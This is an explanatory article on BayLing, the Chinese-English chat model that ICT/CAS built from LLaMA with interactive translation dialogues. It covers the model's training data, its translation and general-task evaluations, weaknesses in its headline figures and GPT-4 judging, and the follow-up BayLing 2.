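# BayLing, the large language model of the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

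## What is BayLing, and how was it trained?

BayLing (百聆, bǎi líng) is a large language model for conversation and translation, mainly in Chinese and English. The language-processing group at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, released it in June 2023 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The group started from LLaMA, a model that Meta had published four months earlier and trained almost entirely on English. The group then trained LLaMA further on about 300,000 examples of requests and answers. In a little over half of those examples, a user asks for a translation and then for changes to it. The group hoped that training on such exchanges would make LLaMA's English abilities usable in Chinese.

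Yang Feng leads the group that developed BayLing, and Shaolei Zhang is the first of the paper's eleven authors. The group worked on machine translation before it turned to chat models. The 2023 list in the institute's *Publications* consists mostly of papers on translating speech and on translating a sentence before the speaker has finished it, and BayLing is the only chat model on it. The institute has since used the name for a series of models. The two from 2023 are BayLing 1, and BayLing 2 followed in 2024.

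### A foundation model with almost no Chinese

LLaMA is a foundation model, which means it was trained only to predict text. The training program feeds the model a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. After enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. But it may well continue a question with another question instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web.

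What such a model can do in a language depends heavily on how much of that language it trained on. According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), web pages make up 82% of LLaMA's training data, and for the larger of the two web collections the team kept only pages that its software classified as English. The Wikipedia portion covers twenty languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, so it does not include Chinese. The rest is code, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Some Chinese probably slipped through, for instance in code comments, but very little. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, provides further evidence of this. It builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so the order of the merges holds traces of the languages in the data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses those traces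 to estimate the share of Chinese at 0.0%.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) write in *BayLing* that LLaMA's training text contains about 1.4 trillion tokens. That is correct for the whole data set and for the two largest LLaMA models, but the 7B and 13B models, which the group used, were trained on 1.0 trillion.

A foundation model needs instruction tuning before it is much use in conversation. Developers train it on pairs of requests and good answers until it does what users ask. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how cheap this stage could be. The Stanford team gave 175 human-written pairs to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and had it generate 52,000 more for under $500. Training LLaMA-7B on the generated pairs took three hours on eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's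 89 times. The test was small and the developers were the judges, but it suggested that a model already competent in a language can learn to follow requests in that language from fairly little data.

Building a good Chinese assistant from LLaMA was harder because it meant collecting a large body of Chinese text to continue the first stage of training, then writing Chinese requests and answers for the second. Zhang and colleagues describe both tasks as heavy burdens. The first stage also takes most of the computing. A table in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of another chat model that started from LLaMA, lists 82,000 processor-hours for training LLaMA-7B. Alpaca's training took three hours on eight processors, or 24 processor-hours. The BayLing group wanted to stay near the low end of that range and still get a model that worked in Chinese.

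### Three meanings of "alignment"

The title of the BayLing paper includes the phrase "cross-lingual alignment", which readers who know "alignment" from debates about AI risk can easily misread.

Language alignment, as the title uses the term, means that a model handles the same meaning in much the same way in any language. It concerns linguistic competence, not safety. If an English sentence about the boiling point of water and its Chinese equivalent lead to similar states inside the model, the model should be able to do with the Chinese sentence whatever it can do with the English one, such as answer a question about it or correct a mistake in it.

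When Zhang and colleagues write about aligning a model with human intent or preferences, they mean getting it to do what the user asked, in the form the user wanted. Some developers do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training favours the kind they rate highly. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes a lot of labour, and they used only instruction tuning.

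In AI safety, "alignment" has a wider meaning: a system's aims and conduct remain acceptable to people, even when it is very capable or a user requests something harmful. BayLing is not an alignment project in this sense. The group tested translation, revision of translations, general requests and examination questions, but did not test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The closest it came was a sample conversation under the heading "Values" in the project's code repository, ICT/CAS's *BayLing* (2023). A parent asks for a letter to a daughter with poor marks, titled "You are truly worthless", and the model's letter tells her that she has strengths of her own. The answer is kind, but the group picked the example, and a single exchange can't show how the model usually behaves.

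### The transfer hypothesis

LLaMA could already write a letter or explain a chemical reaction in English. Chemistry is the same in Chinese, so Zhang and colleagues consider it wasteful to teach the model the subject again through a second body of text. They think the model mainly lacks a connection between what it can do in English and Chinese sentences. Such a connection would allow cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of abilities or knowledge from another.

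Training on translation should connect the languages. Learning to translate between Chinese and English in both directions favours parameters that treat a sentence and its translation as equivalents. Zhang and colleagues add that connecting languages takes far less data than building fluency in a language from scratch, citing work by Xavier Garcia and colleagues on translation from a handful of examples. If that is right, fine-tuning could connect the languages without a second round of pretraining.

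The group chose *interactive* translation because the request in a plain translation exercise is always the same, which teaches a model little about following instructions. In interactive translation, the user asks for a translation and then, over several turns, for changes to it. Each new request sets a condition on wording, grammar, style or length, and the model has to work out what the request refers to in the earlier turns. The exercise would therefore train both translation and instruction following.

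The approach depends on the last step, in which both abilities carry over from translation to other tasks, so that a user who asks in Chinese for a cover letter or a chemistry explanation gets a better one. Translation training does not guarantee this. A model could translate a Chinese chemistry question into perfect English on request and still fail when a user asks the question in Chinese, because training has tied the connection between the languages to requests for translation. But instruction tuning often generalizes beyond its examples, and Alpaca handled requests that were not among its 52,000. Whether the abilities carry over has to be tested.

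Even at its best, the method can transfer only knowledge that LLaMA already has, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If LLaMA's English text held little about ancient Chinese history or the geography of China, translation practice would not supply it. Consistent with this, the repository shows that three weeks after the release, the group published a version of the 13B model with further training on Chinese knowledge and recommended it over the original.

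### One verse, four versions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with a famous couplet by the Tang poet Wang Bo, 海内存知己，天涯若比邻. A fairly literal translation is "With a true friend within the four seas, the ends of the earth are like next door."

The user first asks for an English translation. The answer is accurate but prosaic, saying that friends share a bond across the miles and that distance is no barrier. The user then says the ending should rhyme. The new version rhymes "divide" with "tide" and "side", but it makes less sense, since "as close as tide" is not an English expression. Next the user asks for a version that starts with "Long distance". The answer still rhymes, though this request doesn't mention rhyme: "Long distance may span, yet we understand; friends apart, but near at heart." Finally, the user asks for ten words or fewer and gets seven: "Though miles apart, we're close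 at heart."

The example shows why the exercise might teach more than translation. The model can't interpret "Shorten it" without the earlier turns, and it has to keep the rhyme through two requests in which the user doesn't mention it. But the last answer, though it keeps the rhyme and the length limit, drops the opening "Long distance", which the user had asked for one turn before and had not withdrawn. Including it would have left eight words for the rest. A request to shorten arguably allows some cuts, though a strict reader would mark the answer as a failure. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the omission. It would matter more if many answers in the 160,000 training dialogues were like this one, because the model would then be learning to drop conditions as well as to keep them.

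The finished model behaves in much the same way in a dialogue from the repository. A user writing in Chinese asks BayLing-13B to translate into English a news sentence about a fan who ran onto the pitch in Beijing to hug the footballer Lionel Messi. The translation is serviceable, though it says security staff "dragged" the fan away, while the Chinese says only that they took him out. The user then asks the model to describe Messi as about to receive his eighth Ballon d'Or, and it inserts a clause in the right place and changes nothing else. Finally, the user asks, still in Chinese, for a comment on the incident, and the model writes a sensible paragraph in English. It is unclear whether it should have switched to Chinese, since this was no longer a translation task and the user had not specified a language.

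### Data and settings

The training set combined three collections.

| Collection | Form | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | single turn | English | 52,000 |
| ShareGPT | several turns | mostly English | 90,000 |
| Interactive translation | several turns | requests in English and Chinese; translation among English, Chinese, German and French | 160,000 |

ShareGPT is a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues describe Alpaca and ShareGPT as a supplement that makes the data more varied, but together they make up 142,000 of the 302,000 examples (47%). The answers in both came from OpenAI's models. They are therefore an obvious source, apart from the translation data, of BayLing's general ability to follow requests. ShareGPT also gave BayLing at least some non-English conversation. The translation data is mostly Chinese and English, with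 only a small amount of German and French.

The group trained both sizes on this mixture in the same way, for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples. If each example counts once per epoch, that makes roughly 28,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, was 0.00002. No example could exceed 1,024 tokens. That limit probably restricted Chinese text more than English, because LLaMA's tokenizer breaks characters outside its vocabulary into single bytes, and a common Chinese character takes up three bytes.

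One further setting determines what the model learns from a dialogue. The program computed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on the answers only. For a dialogue of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity is

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running only over those tokens t that belong to answers.

Each answer is conditioned on all the earlier turns, including the user's requests. But the sum leaves out the model's predictions of those requests, so the model learns to respond to users and not to imitate them. In the verse example, the sum would include all four English versions, and the last would be treated as a correct answer even though its opening is missing.

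Once trained, BayLing-13B can run on a graphics card with only 16 gigabytes of memory if its parameters are stored at a reduced precision of eight bits each.

### Where the 160,000 dialogues came from

Zhang and colleagues write surprisingly little about the dialogues, the most important part of BayLing's training data. They state that they built the dialogues automatically and that the requests cover vocabulary, grammar, style, creative changes and more. They do not name the program or model that wrote the answers, identify the source sentences, or describe any quality checks.

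The paper explains that automation was possible because translation is a well-defined task in which the output must mean the same as the input. This is a good argument for the first turn of a dialogue, because large collections of sentences with human translations already exist and a script can add a request to each pair. It is much weaker for later turns, because no such collection holds a rhyming version of a given sentence, then one with a fixed opening, then one in ten words. In early 2023, the most likely source of those revisions was a stronger language model, as it had been for Alpaca, but the paper does not settle this.

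If a model with good Chinese wrote the dialogues, BayLing's improvement in Chinese could come partly from imitating that model rather than from transferring what LLaMA learned in English. Without knowing the source sentences, an outside reader cannot rule out overlap with the sentences in the translation tests. Other researchers also cannot rebuild the data set from the description, so they cannot repeat the experiment with one part changed.

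### Why Vicuna-13B is not a control

Zhang and colleagues compare BayLing with Vicuna-13B and attribute BayLing's better results in Chinese to its interactive translation data. The comparison appears reasonable because both models began as LLaMA-13B, so a gap between them must come from the later training.

The later training differed in several ways, however, any of which could affect a score. LMSYS, a team from Berkeley and other universities, tuned the first version of Vicuna only on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. BayLing's training used 90,000 ShareGPT examples and the Alpaca set. The two ShareGPT figures may not count the same thing, since LMSYS split long conversations into segments. Vicuna's limit on text length was 2,048 tokens, twice BayLing's. LMSYS also filtered its conversations for quality, and the BayLing group may have filtered differently or not at all. The BayLing tests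 used a later version, Vicuna 1.1, which adds a little more uncertainty.

The 2023 paper has no ablation, a controlled test that in this case would mean training LLaMA-13B twice with identical settings, once on all 302,000 examples and once on the 142,000 that involve no translation. Removing the translation dialogues would also remove most of the Chinese from the training set, however, so a drop in Chinese ability might only reflect less training on Chinese. Isolating the effect of translation would take a third run, with 160,000 ordinary Chinese conversations in place of the translation dialogues.

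The comparison with Vicuna still provides some evidence about the translation data's effect. BayLing's lead was larger on Chinese requests than on English ones, in both single-turn and two-turn tests. The extra Alpaca examples were all in English, so they would hardly produce that pattern, but 160,000 dialogues full of Chinese would. The translation data therefore very likely helped BayLing's Chinese. The comparison doesn't establish whether it helped by linking Chinese to what LLaMA could do in English, as the group set out to show, or simply by giving the model a lot of Chinese to learn from.

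## How well did BayLing do in its 2023 tests?

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that BayLing reached 95% of GPT-4's ability at plain translation, 96% of GPT-3.5-turbo's at interactive translation and 89% of GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on general tasks. They also report that it came second to GPT-3.5-turbo on the Chinese and American college entrance exams. GPT-3.5-turbo was the OpenAI model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, and GPT-4 was its stronger successor.

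The paper's tables show that BayLing-13B was the best of the open chat models tested at translating between Chinese and English, and that it usually beat Vicuna-13B when users wrote in Chinese. But they also show that the percentages overstate how close BayLing came to OpenAI's models, and that the claim about the American exam is wrong.

### What "95% of GPT-4" means

The translation test used the test sets from WMT22, a 2022 machine translation conference. They contain conversations, news, social media posts and text from online shops. Zhang and colleagues scored every system with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and COMET, a trained model that estimates how well a translation keeps the meaning.

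| Direction | COMET: BayLing-13B | COMET: GPT-4 | Ratio | BLEU: BayLing-13B | BLEU: GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 77.72 | 82.79 | 94% | 20.12 | 27.20 | 74% |
| English to Chinese | 84.62 | 87.49 | 97% | 37.92 | 43.98 | 86% |
| German to English | 83.02 | 85.62 | 97% | 27.34 | 33.87 | 81% |
| English to German | 82.69 | 87.44 | 95% | 25.62 | 35.38 | 72% |

The COMET ratios average a little over 95%, so the headline figure is calculated correctly. But very bad translations also get substantial COMET scores. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English chat model, could barely translate from English into German. It scored 2.3 on BLEU but 46.6 on COMET, more than half of GPT-4's COMET score. Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024) report a similar case in *Adapting Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation*. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.7 on BLEU and 40.1 on COMET when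 translating from English into nine other languages, while GPT-4-turbo averaged 27.0 and 86.3.

One system's score as a percentage of another's measures their relative ability only if a score of zero means no ability. For English-to-German translation, if ChatGLM's score of 46.6 were treated as zero, BayLing's 95% would fall to 88%.

Many models come close to GPT-4 by the headline's measure, the percentage of GPT-4's score. Vicuna-13B averages 91% over the same four translation directions. Even Alpaca-7B, which was tuned only on English, reaches 95% from German to English. On a different test set, *Tower* (2024) lists an English-to-Chinese score of 84.83 for Llama 2 13B, a foundation model without any translation tuning, which is 95% of GPT-4's 88.87.

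On BLEU, BayLing scored about 78% as high as GPT-4 on average, but this isn't the true figure either. A good translation gets a lower BLEU score if it uses different words from the reference, and Wu and colleagues note that BLEU agrees poorly with human judgment. The order of the systems is more informative than the ratios. BayLing-13B came behind GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Translate in all four directions on both scores, and ahead of every other chat model. Its COMET lead over Vicuna was about 4 to 6 points in the Chinese directions and a little over 2 in the German ones, which fits a training set with much more Chinese than German. NLLB-3.3B, Meta's translation-only model, beat BayLing in both German directions, but BayLing led on COMET in both Chinese ones.

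The larger BayLing model was hardly better than the smaller one, BayLing-7B. The smaller model had the higher BLEU score in all four translation directions, and the two models' COMET scores never differed by more than about half a point.

Zhang and colleagues did not disclose the source of the training sentences. Their repository lists the WMT22 data licence among the terms for the online demo, along with those of LLaMA, OpenAI and ShareGPT. They may have listed it only because they published translations of the test sets. But the WMT conference also distributes training data, and if the dialogues drew on it, BayLing was trained on text chosen for the same competition. That would be legitimate, but it would give BayLing an advantage over a general chat model such as Vicuna.

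### Languages outside the translation data

Zhang and colleagues also tried ten directions that the translation dialogues did not cover. Averaging their COMET scores by group gives a mixed result.

| Directions | BayLing-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian into English | 79.3 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| English into the same four languages | 71.9 | 77.0 | 87.1 |
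| German to French and French to German | 79.0 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

BayLing beats Vicuna on average in these translation directions, by 76.3 to 75.4, but only because of German and French, two languages it had been trained on in combination with English. Vicuna is ahead over the other eight directions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding carries over to new languages more easily than writing does. From English to Japanese, BayLing-13B's BLEU score was 6.1 and Vicuna's was 11.9, although both models started from the same LLaMA model. BayLing's training may have reduced its ability to write in languages the training didn't cover, or the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna may have included more of those languages.

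Later scores for BayLing-7B in *AlignX* (2025), which cover ten languages, show the same imbalance. The model averaged 21.6 when translating into English and 11.3 when translating out of it, with scores below 2.5 into Arabic, Greek and Hindi. It scored 19.8 from English to Chinese but only 5.7 from German to Chinese. Training it to translate between English and each of those languages evidently did not prepare it well to translate between German and Chinese.

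### Translations with conditions

A chat model's advantage over Google Translate is that the user can attach conditions to a translation. To test this, the group told each model to include certain words. BayLing-13B did so in 54% of cases from Chinese to English and 64% from English to Chinese, compared with 20% and 18% without the instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo included the words more often, in 66% and 70% of cases. Vicuna included them in 46% and 63%, so BayLing did clearly better than Vicuna only when translating into English.

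BayLing did better on quality than OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, in a task close to what BayLing had been trained on. In English-to-Chinese translation, requiring certain words lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's COMET score from 86.8 to 78.9 because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the model sometimes merely repeated those words. BayLing-13B's score rose from 84.6 to 86.2. If the required words came from the reference translations, they would have worked as hints, which would help explain the rise, but Zhang and colleagues do not say where the words came from.

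BayLing also translated almost equally well whether the request was in English or Chinese, with a difference of less than 0.2 COMET points. ChatGLM's scores shifted by up to 2.1 points and Vicuna's by up to 1.5. However, this is weak evidence of transfer between languages, since BayLing's training included translation requests in both.

### Interactive translation with human judges

For interactive translation the group turned to people. Five annotators, all English majors who had passed a national proficiency exam, worked through 60 sentences, half of them Chinese and half English. They held four-turn dialogues with five systems without knowing which was which, writing in Chinese for half of the cases. Some requests concerned vocabulary, grammar or style, and others were looser suggestions or called for something creative. The annotators then scored each system from 1 to 10 and ranked all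 five. These are the shares of first places:

| System | Translation | Instruction following | Multi-turn interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| BayLing-13B | 18% | 30% | 20% |
| BayLing-7B | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Vicuna-13B | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 5% | 3% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues do not show how they arrived at "96%". It can't come from the number of first places, because even in instruction following, BayLing-13B's best category, 30 is only 75% of 40. It is most likely the ratio of the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10, which appear only in a chart without figures. Averages of 7.7 and 8.0 would give 96%, even if annotators preferred the same system nearly every time. The abstract also wrongly names GPT-3.5-turbo as the rival. The annotators used the ChatGPT website, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more powerful than the GPT-3.5-turbo they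 reached through OpenAI's programming interface, so the mistake makes BayLing's result look less impressive.

The test was well designed but small. The percentages fit whole numbers out of 60, which would put the two BayLing models one sentence apart in translation, with 11 first places against 10. The ranking may also be slightly unfair to BayLing-13B, because it competed with a smaller version of itself. Together the two took 47% of first places for instruction following, more than ChatGPT, and without the smaller model, some of its share would presumably have gone to the larger one. BayLing-13B followed specific requests on vocabulary, grammar and style about as well as ChatGPT, but did worse on suggestions and creative requests.

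### BayLing-80

The group built BayLing-80 to test whether the model's abilities carry over from translation to other work, which none of the earlier tests measured. They started with the 80 English questions that LMSYS had used to test Vicuna, gave each a follow-up that makes sense only in light of the first turn, and translated everything into Chinese. With each question in two languages and in one-turn and two-turn versions, there are 320 cases. In one two-turn case, the user asks for a letter recommending a student for a graduate programme in computer science, then gives the student's name, William, his grade average of 3.95 and his hope of doing research in artificial intelligence.

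GPT-4 acted as the judge. It read BayLing-13B's answer next to a rival's and gave each a score from 1 to 10.

| Requests | BayLing's total | GPT-3.5-turbo's total | Ratio | Wins–ties–losses against GPT-3.5-turbo | Wins–ties–losses against Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, English | 631.0 | 694.0 | 91% | 31–8–41 | 44–10–26 |
| One turn, Chinese | 592.0 | 687.0 | 86% | 26–12–42 | 52–8–20 |
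| Two turns, English | 643.0 | 700.5 | 92% | 32–11–37 | 48–5–27 |
| Two turns, Chinese | 590.5 | 671.5 | 88% | 28–8–44 | 58–5–17 |

The headline figure of 89% is the ratio of BayLing's average score to GPT-3.5-turbo's, about 7.7 points per answer against 8.6. In direct comparison, BayLing won 117 cases, tied 39 and lost 164, so it did at least as well as GPT-3.5-turbo in 49% of them. Zhang and colleagues report this share as 50% in the paper and 45% in the repository.

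Score ratios are no more reliable here than in translation. When LMSYS announced Vicuna, it claimed that the model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality on the same English questions, also with GPT-4 as judge. BayLing won its direct comparison with Vicuna on those questions by 44 to 26, although the two ratios suggested that the models were about equal.

The results in Chinese are the most relevant to the group's hypothesis. BayLing beat Vicuna by a wide margin and ChatGLM-6B by 88 wins to 57. ChatGLM's developers had trained it on a great deal of Chinese text, but it is less than half BayLing's size. BayLing came closer to GPT-3.5-turbo in English than in Chinese, so any benefit from the translation training did not bring its Chinese up to the level of its English.

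### Can GPT-4 judge fairly?

A judge model's verdict may depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed this with GPT-4 on the same 80 English questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of its comparisons with ChatGPT when its answer came first, but 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the answers changed 37 of the 80 verdicts, even though the prompt told GPT-4 to ignore the order. When Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, the swap changed only four verdicts. The bias therefore matters most when the models are close, as BayLing and GPT-3.5-turbo were.

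Zhang and colleagues took one precaution from this work and had GPT-4 write out its reasons before giving scores. Wang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators only from 52.7% to 56.5%, compared with an average of 71.7% for the individual annotators. Wang and colleagues' other remedy was to judge every pair in both orders, which the BayLing paper does not mention doing. In nine GPT-4 reviews printed in its appendix, BayLing's answer always comes first. If that was true throughout, and if order affected the scores as strongly as it did for Vicuna, a rough estimate is that averaging over both orders would cut BayLing's win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo from 37% to about 23%.

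The reviews also suggest what GPT-4 rewarded. It gave BayLing's letter for William a 9 and GPT-3.5-turbo's a 7, partly because BayLing's described William's achievements more fully. The only achievement the user had mentioned was his grade average, and both models made up others. BayLing's letter says he won international competitions and published several papers. Its opening is also garbled, recommending "this student" on William's behalf, but GPT-4 didn't mention this in its review.

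Later research has not settled how far to trust such judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer models and found that position bias had almost disappeared in some, but in two others the answer in one position won more than 60% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Norman and colleagues found hardly any preference for longer answers, but most of the models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) had one.

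*BabelJudge* (2026) adds to the known biases a judge's preference for answers from its own family of models. BayLing was trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models, so an OpenAI judge might favor its style. That could have helped it against ChatGLM, but hardly against Vicuna, which was also trained on ChatGPT conversations. BayLing's wide margins over Vicuna in Chinese are therefore better evidence than its closer results against GPT-3.5-turbo.

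### Examinations

The group tested the models on AGIEval, a collection of real exam questions with fixed answers, so no judge was needed. It gave the models no worked examples. On the nine subjects from the GaoKao, China's college entrance exam, BayLing-13B averaged 32.13%, compared with 43.87% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 31.83% for ChatGLM-6B and 29.36% for Vicuna-13B.

BayLing's second place on the Chinese exam depends on its score in English, one of the nine subjects, where it got 69.28% and ChatGLM got 52.29%. Over the other eight subjects, ChatGLM scored 29.3%, BayLing 27.5% and Vicuna 24.1%. These scores are low, since most of the questions offer four options and guessing would earn about a quarter of the marks.

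The pattern across subjects partly supports the group's account of transfer. BayLing beat ChatGLM in physics, chemistry and biology, where the facts are the same in any language. It lost in geography and history, where any gaps in LLaMA's knowledge of China would lower its scores. Zhang and colleagues call BayLing's scores in these two subjects "slightly lower", although the gap in history was 20 points.

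Vicuna-13B averaged 35.97% on the English-language exams, ahead of BayLing's 35.31%. These averages leave out a logic test in Chinese that appears in the same table, while GPT-3.5-turbo's printed average of 49.30% includes it. Including it lowers BayLing's average to 34.9% and Vicuna's to 35.2%, so Vicuna stays ahead. The abstract's claim concerns the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where BayLing did worse still. Vicuna and ChatGLM both beat it in mathematics and reading. It led them only on a version of the reading test without the passages, and it came fourth on the average of the three parts.

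BayLing was weak at mathematics in all the tests. BayLing-13B got 0.85% of the GaoKao fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions right, though GPT-3.5-turbo did no better. On BayLing-80, where GPT-4 graded the answers, BayLing also scored well below GPT-3.5-turbo in mathematics, coding and rough numerical estimates.

In the repository, Zhang and colleagues concede that BayLing is not good at reasoning, mathematics or coding, and one of their sample conversations shows this. A user asks in Chinese how many atoms there are in a grain of salt. BayLing-13B correctly gives the formula NaCl but misidentifies the sodium as hydrogen. It then adds the atomic numbers of hydrogen and chlorine, 1 and 17, and answers that the grain contains 18 atoms. The real number is around a billion billion. When asked to compare this with the number of stars in the Milky Way, it gives a figure of about 1,000 stars, but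 there are at least 100 billion. LLaMA's English training data surely included the fact that Na stands for sodium. The group did not publish an answer to the same question in English, which would have helped show whether BayLing could not access that knowledge from Chinese or reasoned badly in both languages.

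## Did later work confirm that translation training carries ability between languages?

Later work only partly confirmed that translation training carries ability between languages. Several teams have found that models trained partly on translation also get better at reading and answering questions in other languages. But the largest gains come from tests that give the model a passage containing the answer. There is much less evidence that translation training makes knowledge learned in English available in other languages. BayLing 2, the group's second attempt, improved translation into rare languages, but its Llama 3 version did worse on most general tests than the model it was built from.

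### BayLing 2

*BayLing 2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from four languages to more than 100. Its training set has 3.2 million examples, about ten times as many as BayLing 1's. Ordinary requests in Chinese make up 43.2% of the set, ordinary requests in English 26.2%, and cross-lingual examples the remaining 30.6%. The cross-lingual examples are mostly translation between Chinese or English, the pivot languages, and one of the other languages. Interactive translation is now one of four kinds of exercise, alongside translation of single sentences, translation of whole documents, and translation with set conditions. The paper does not give the share of each kind.

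This design tests transfer more cleanly than BayLing 1's did, because the training set contains no ordinary requests in languages such as Yoruba or Lao, only translation to and from them. If the model gets better at answering questions in Yoruba, it did not learn this from Yoruba questions and answers.

The group started from three models that Meta had already tuned for conversation: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each BayLing 2 model can therefore be compared with its own base, which is fairer than comparing BayLing 1 with Vicuna. These are the COMET scores of the Llama 3 version on WMT22:

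| Language | From English: Llama 3 | From English: BayLing-2-8B | Into English: Llama 3 | Into English: BayLing-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 80.55 | 85.75 | 80.44 | 79.75 |
| German | 82.18 | 84.53 | 83.84 | 83.55 |
| Czech | 83.24 | 87.55 | 83.47 | 83.16 |
| Japanese | 65.43 | 83.34 | 78.83 | 79.25 |
| Russian | 82.92 | 86.79 | 84.08 | 83.15 |
| Ukrainian | 80.69 | 85.97 | 82.75 | 81.89 |

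BayLing-2-8B gains in all six directions from English, by 6.5 points on average, and loses a little in five of the six into English. But much of the gain may have little to do with translation skill. Chat models sometimes answer a translation request in the wrong language, and Zhang and colleagues saw this in their base models. They therefore put one sample translation in each prompt for Flores-101, a test set covering 101 languages. With that help, Llama 3 scored 88.26 from English to Japanese, slightly more than BayLing's 87.94. Across the six languages in the table, BayLing's average lead shrank to about half a point (taking the more plausible of two conflicting scores that the paper prints for Chinese). The test sentences differ, so the comparison is rough, but a single example seems to produce most of the gain that the training did for these languages.

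The training improved translation more for languages in which Llama 3 had little ability. BLEU rose from 2.7 to 9.2 from English to Yoruba, and from 7.7 to 17.4 from English to Maori. Averaged over 100 languages, COMET rose from 67.17 to 70.88 out of English and from 63.57 to 67.86 out of Chinese, but it barely changed into English and fell from 71.91 to 69.43 into Chinese. Scores fell sharply for some languages with their own scripts. From Armenian to English, for example, BLEU fell from 29.8 to 18.2. The training mainly improved writing, whereas with BayLing 1, understanding had carried over to new languages more easily than writing.

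### Did Llama 3 leave less to gain?

On general tests, BayLing-2-8B scored below its base model in seven of nine cases. Its score fell from 51.2% to 48.4% on CMMLU and from 51.1% to 46.4% on C-Eval, both collections of Chinese exam questions. On a test of ancient Chinese, the score fell from 39.6% to 32.7%, even though more than two-fifths of the model's training examples were in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on widely used languages minimal, which understates these losses.

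BayLing-2-7B, by contrast, beat its base model on all nine tests, and its CMMLU score rose from 32.6% to 39.2%. This may be because Llama 2 was weak in Chinese and had more to learn, which would explain smaller gains with Llama 3 but not losses. The losses more likely occurred because the new training overwrote some of what the model had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The group may have expected this, since it used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama 3 version. Because the learning rates differed, comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of a stronger base.

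### The missing ablation arrives

Unlike the 2023 paper, the 2024 paper includes an ablation, in which the group trained Llama 3 again without the cross-lingual examples. Scores fell on the Chinese benchmarks, and on the reading test Belebele in languages with little training text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cross-lingual examples transfer knowledge and comprehension to those languages and prevent conflicts between Chinese and English.

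The Belebele scores are weak evidence for the first conclusion. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Over the 19 languages in the paper, Llama 3 averages 31.7% and BayLing-2-8B 33.5%. The difference is about 17 questions out of 900, too few to rule out luck in any single language. BayLing scored higher than Llama 3 in 18 of the 19, which suggests a real effect, but Belebele uses the same questions in every language, so these are not 19 independent results. The effect is also small compared with the gap between languages. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, and it scored 80.3% in English but 55.4% in Hindi.

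Belebele also supplies the passage that contains the answer, so it measures comprehension much more than knowledge. Multilingual ARC, a set of school science questions, would be a better test of knowledge. BayLing-2-8B beat Llama 3 on it in all nine languages shown, but its best score was 16.8%, which is lower than guessing among four options would get. Something other than knowledge, perhaps how the software read the answers, must have affected the results.

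The ablation also has a weakness that a simple ablation of BayLing 1 would have had. The paper does not describe replacing the nearly one million deleted examples, so Yoruba scores could have fallen just because the model was trained on less Yoruba.

The result on Chinese is more informative because all the ordinary Chinese requests stayed in the training set. A shortage of Chinese can't explain the drop, so the translation data probably helped. But even the full BayLing-2-8B scored below Llama 3 on CMMLU and C-Eval. On those tests, the translation data reduced the damage from further training without adding ability.

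The ablation also does not isolate interactive translation, the distinctive idea of BayLing 1. The group removed all four kinds of translation exercise together, so it remains unknown whether a dialogue full of revisions teaches a model more than plain sentence pairs.

### What other teams found

Ranaldi, Pucci and Freitas (2023), of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and the University of Manchester, made a comparison closer to the 2023 hypothesis. In *Empowering Cross-lingual Abilities of Instruction-tuned Large Language Models by Translation-following demonstrations*, they tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca's requests translated into Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Spanish or German, then repeated the training with 20,000 translation examples added for each language. Average accuracy rose from about a third to about two-thirds on two tests where the model has to find the answer in a passage.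 The gain was 8 points on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from chemistry to law, and 4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

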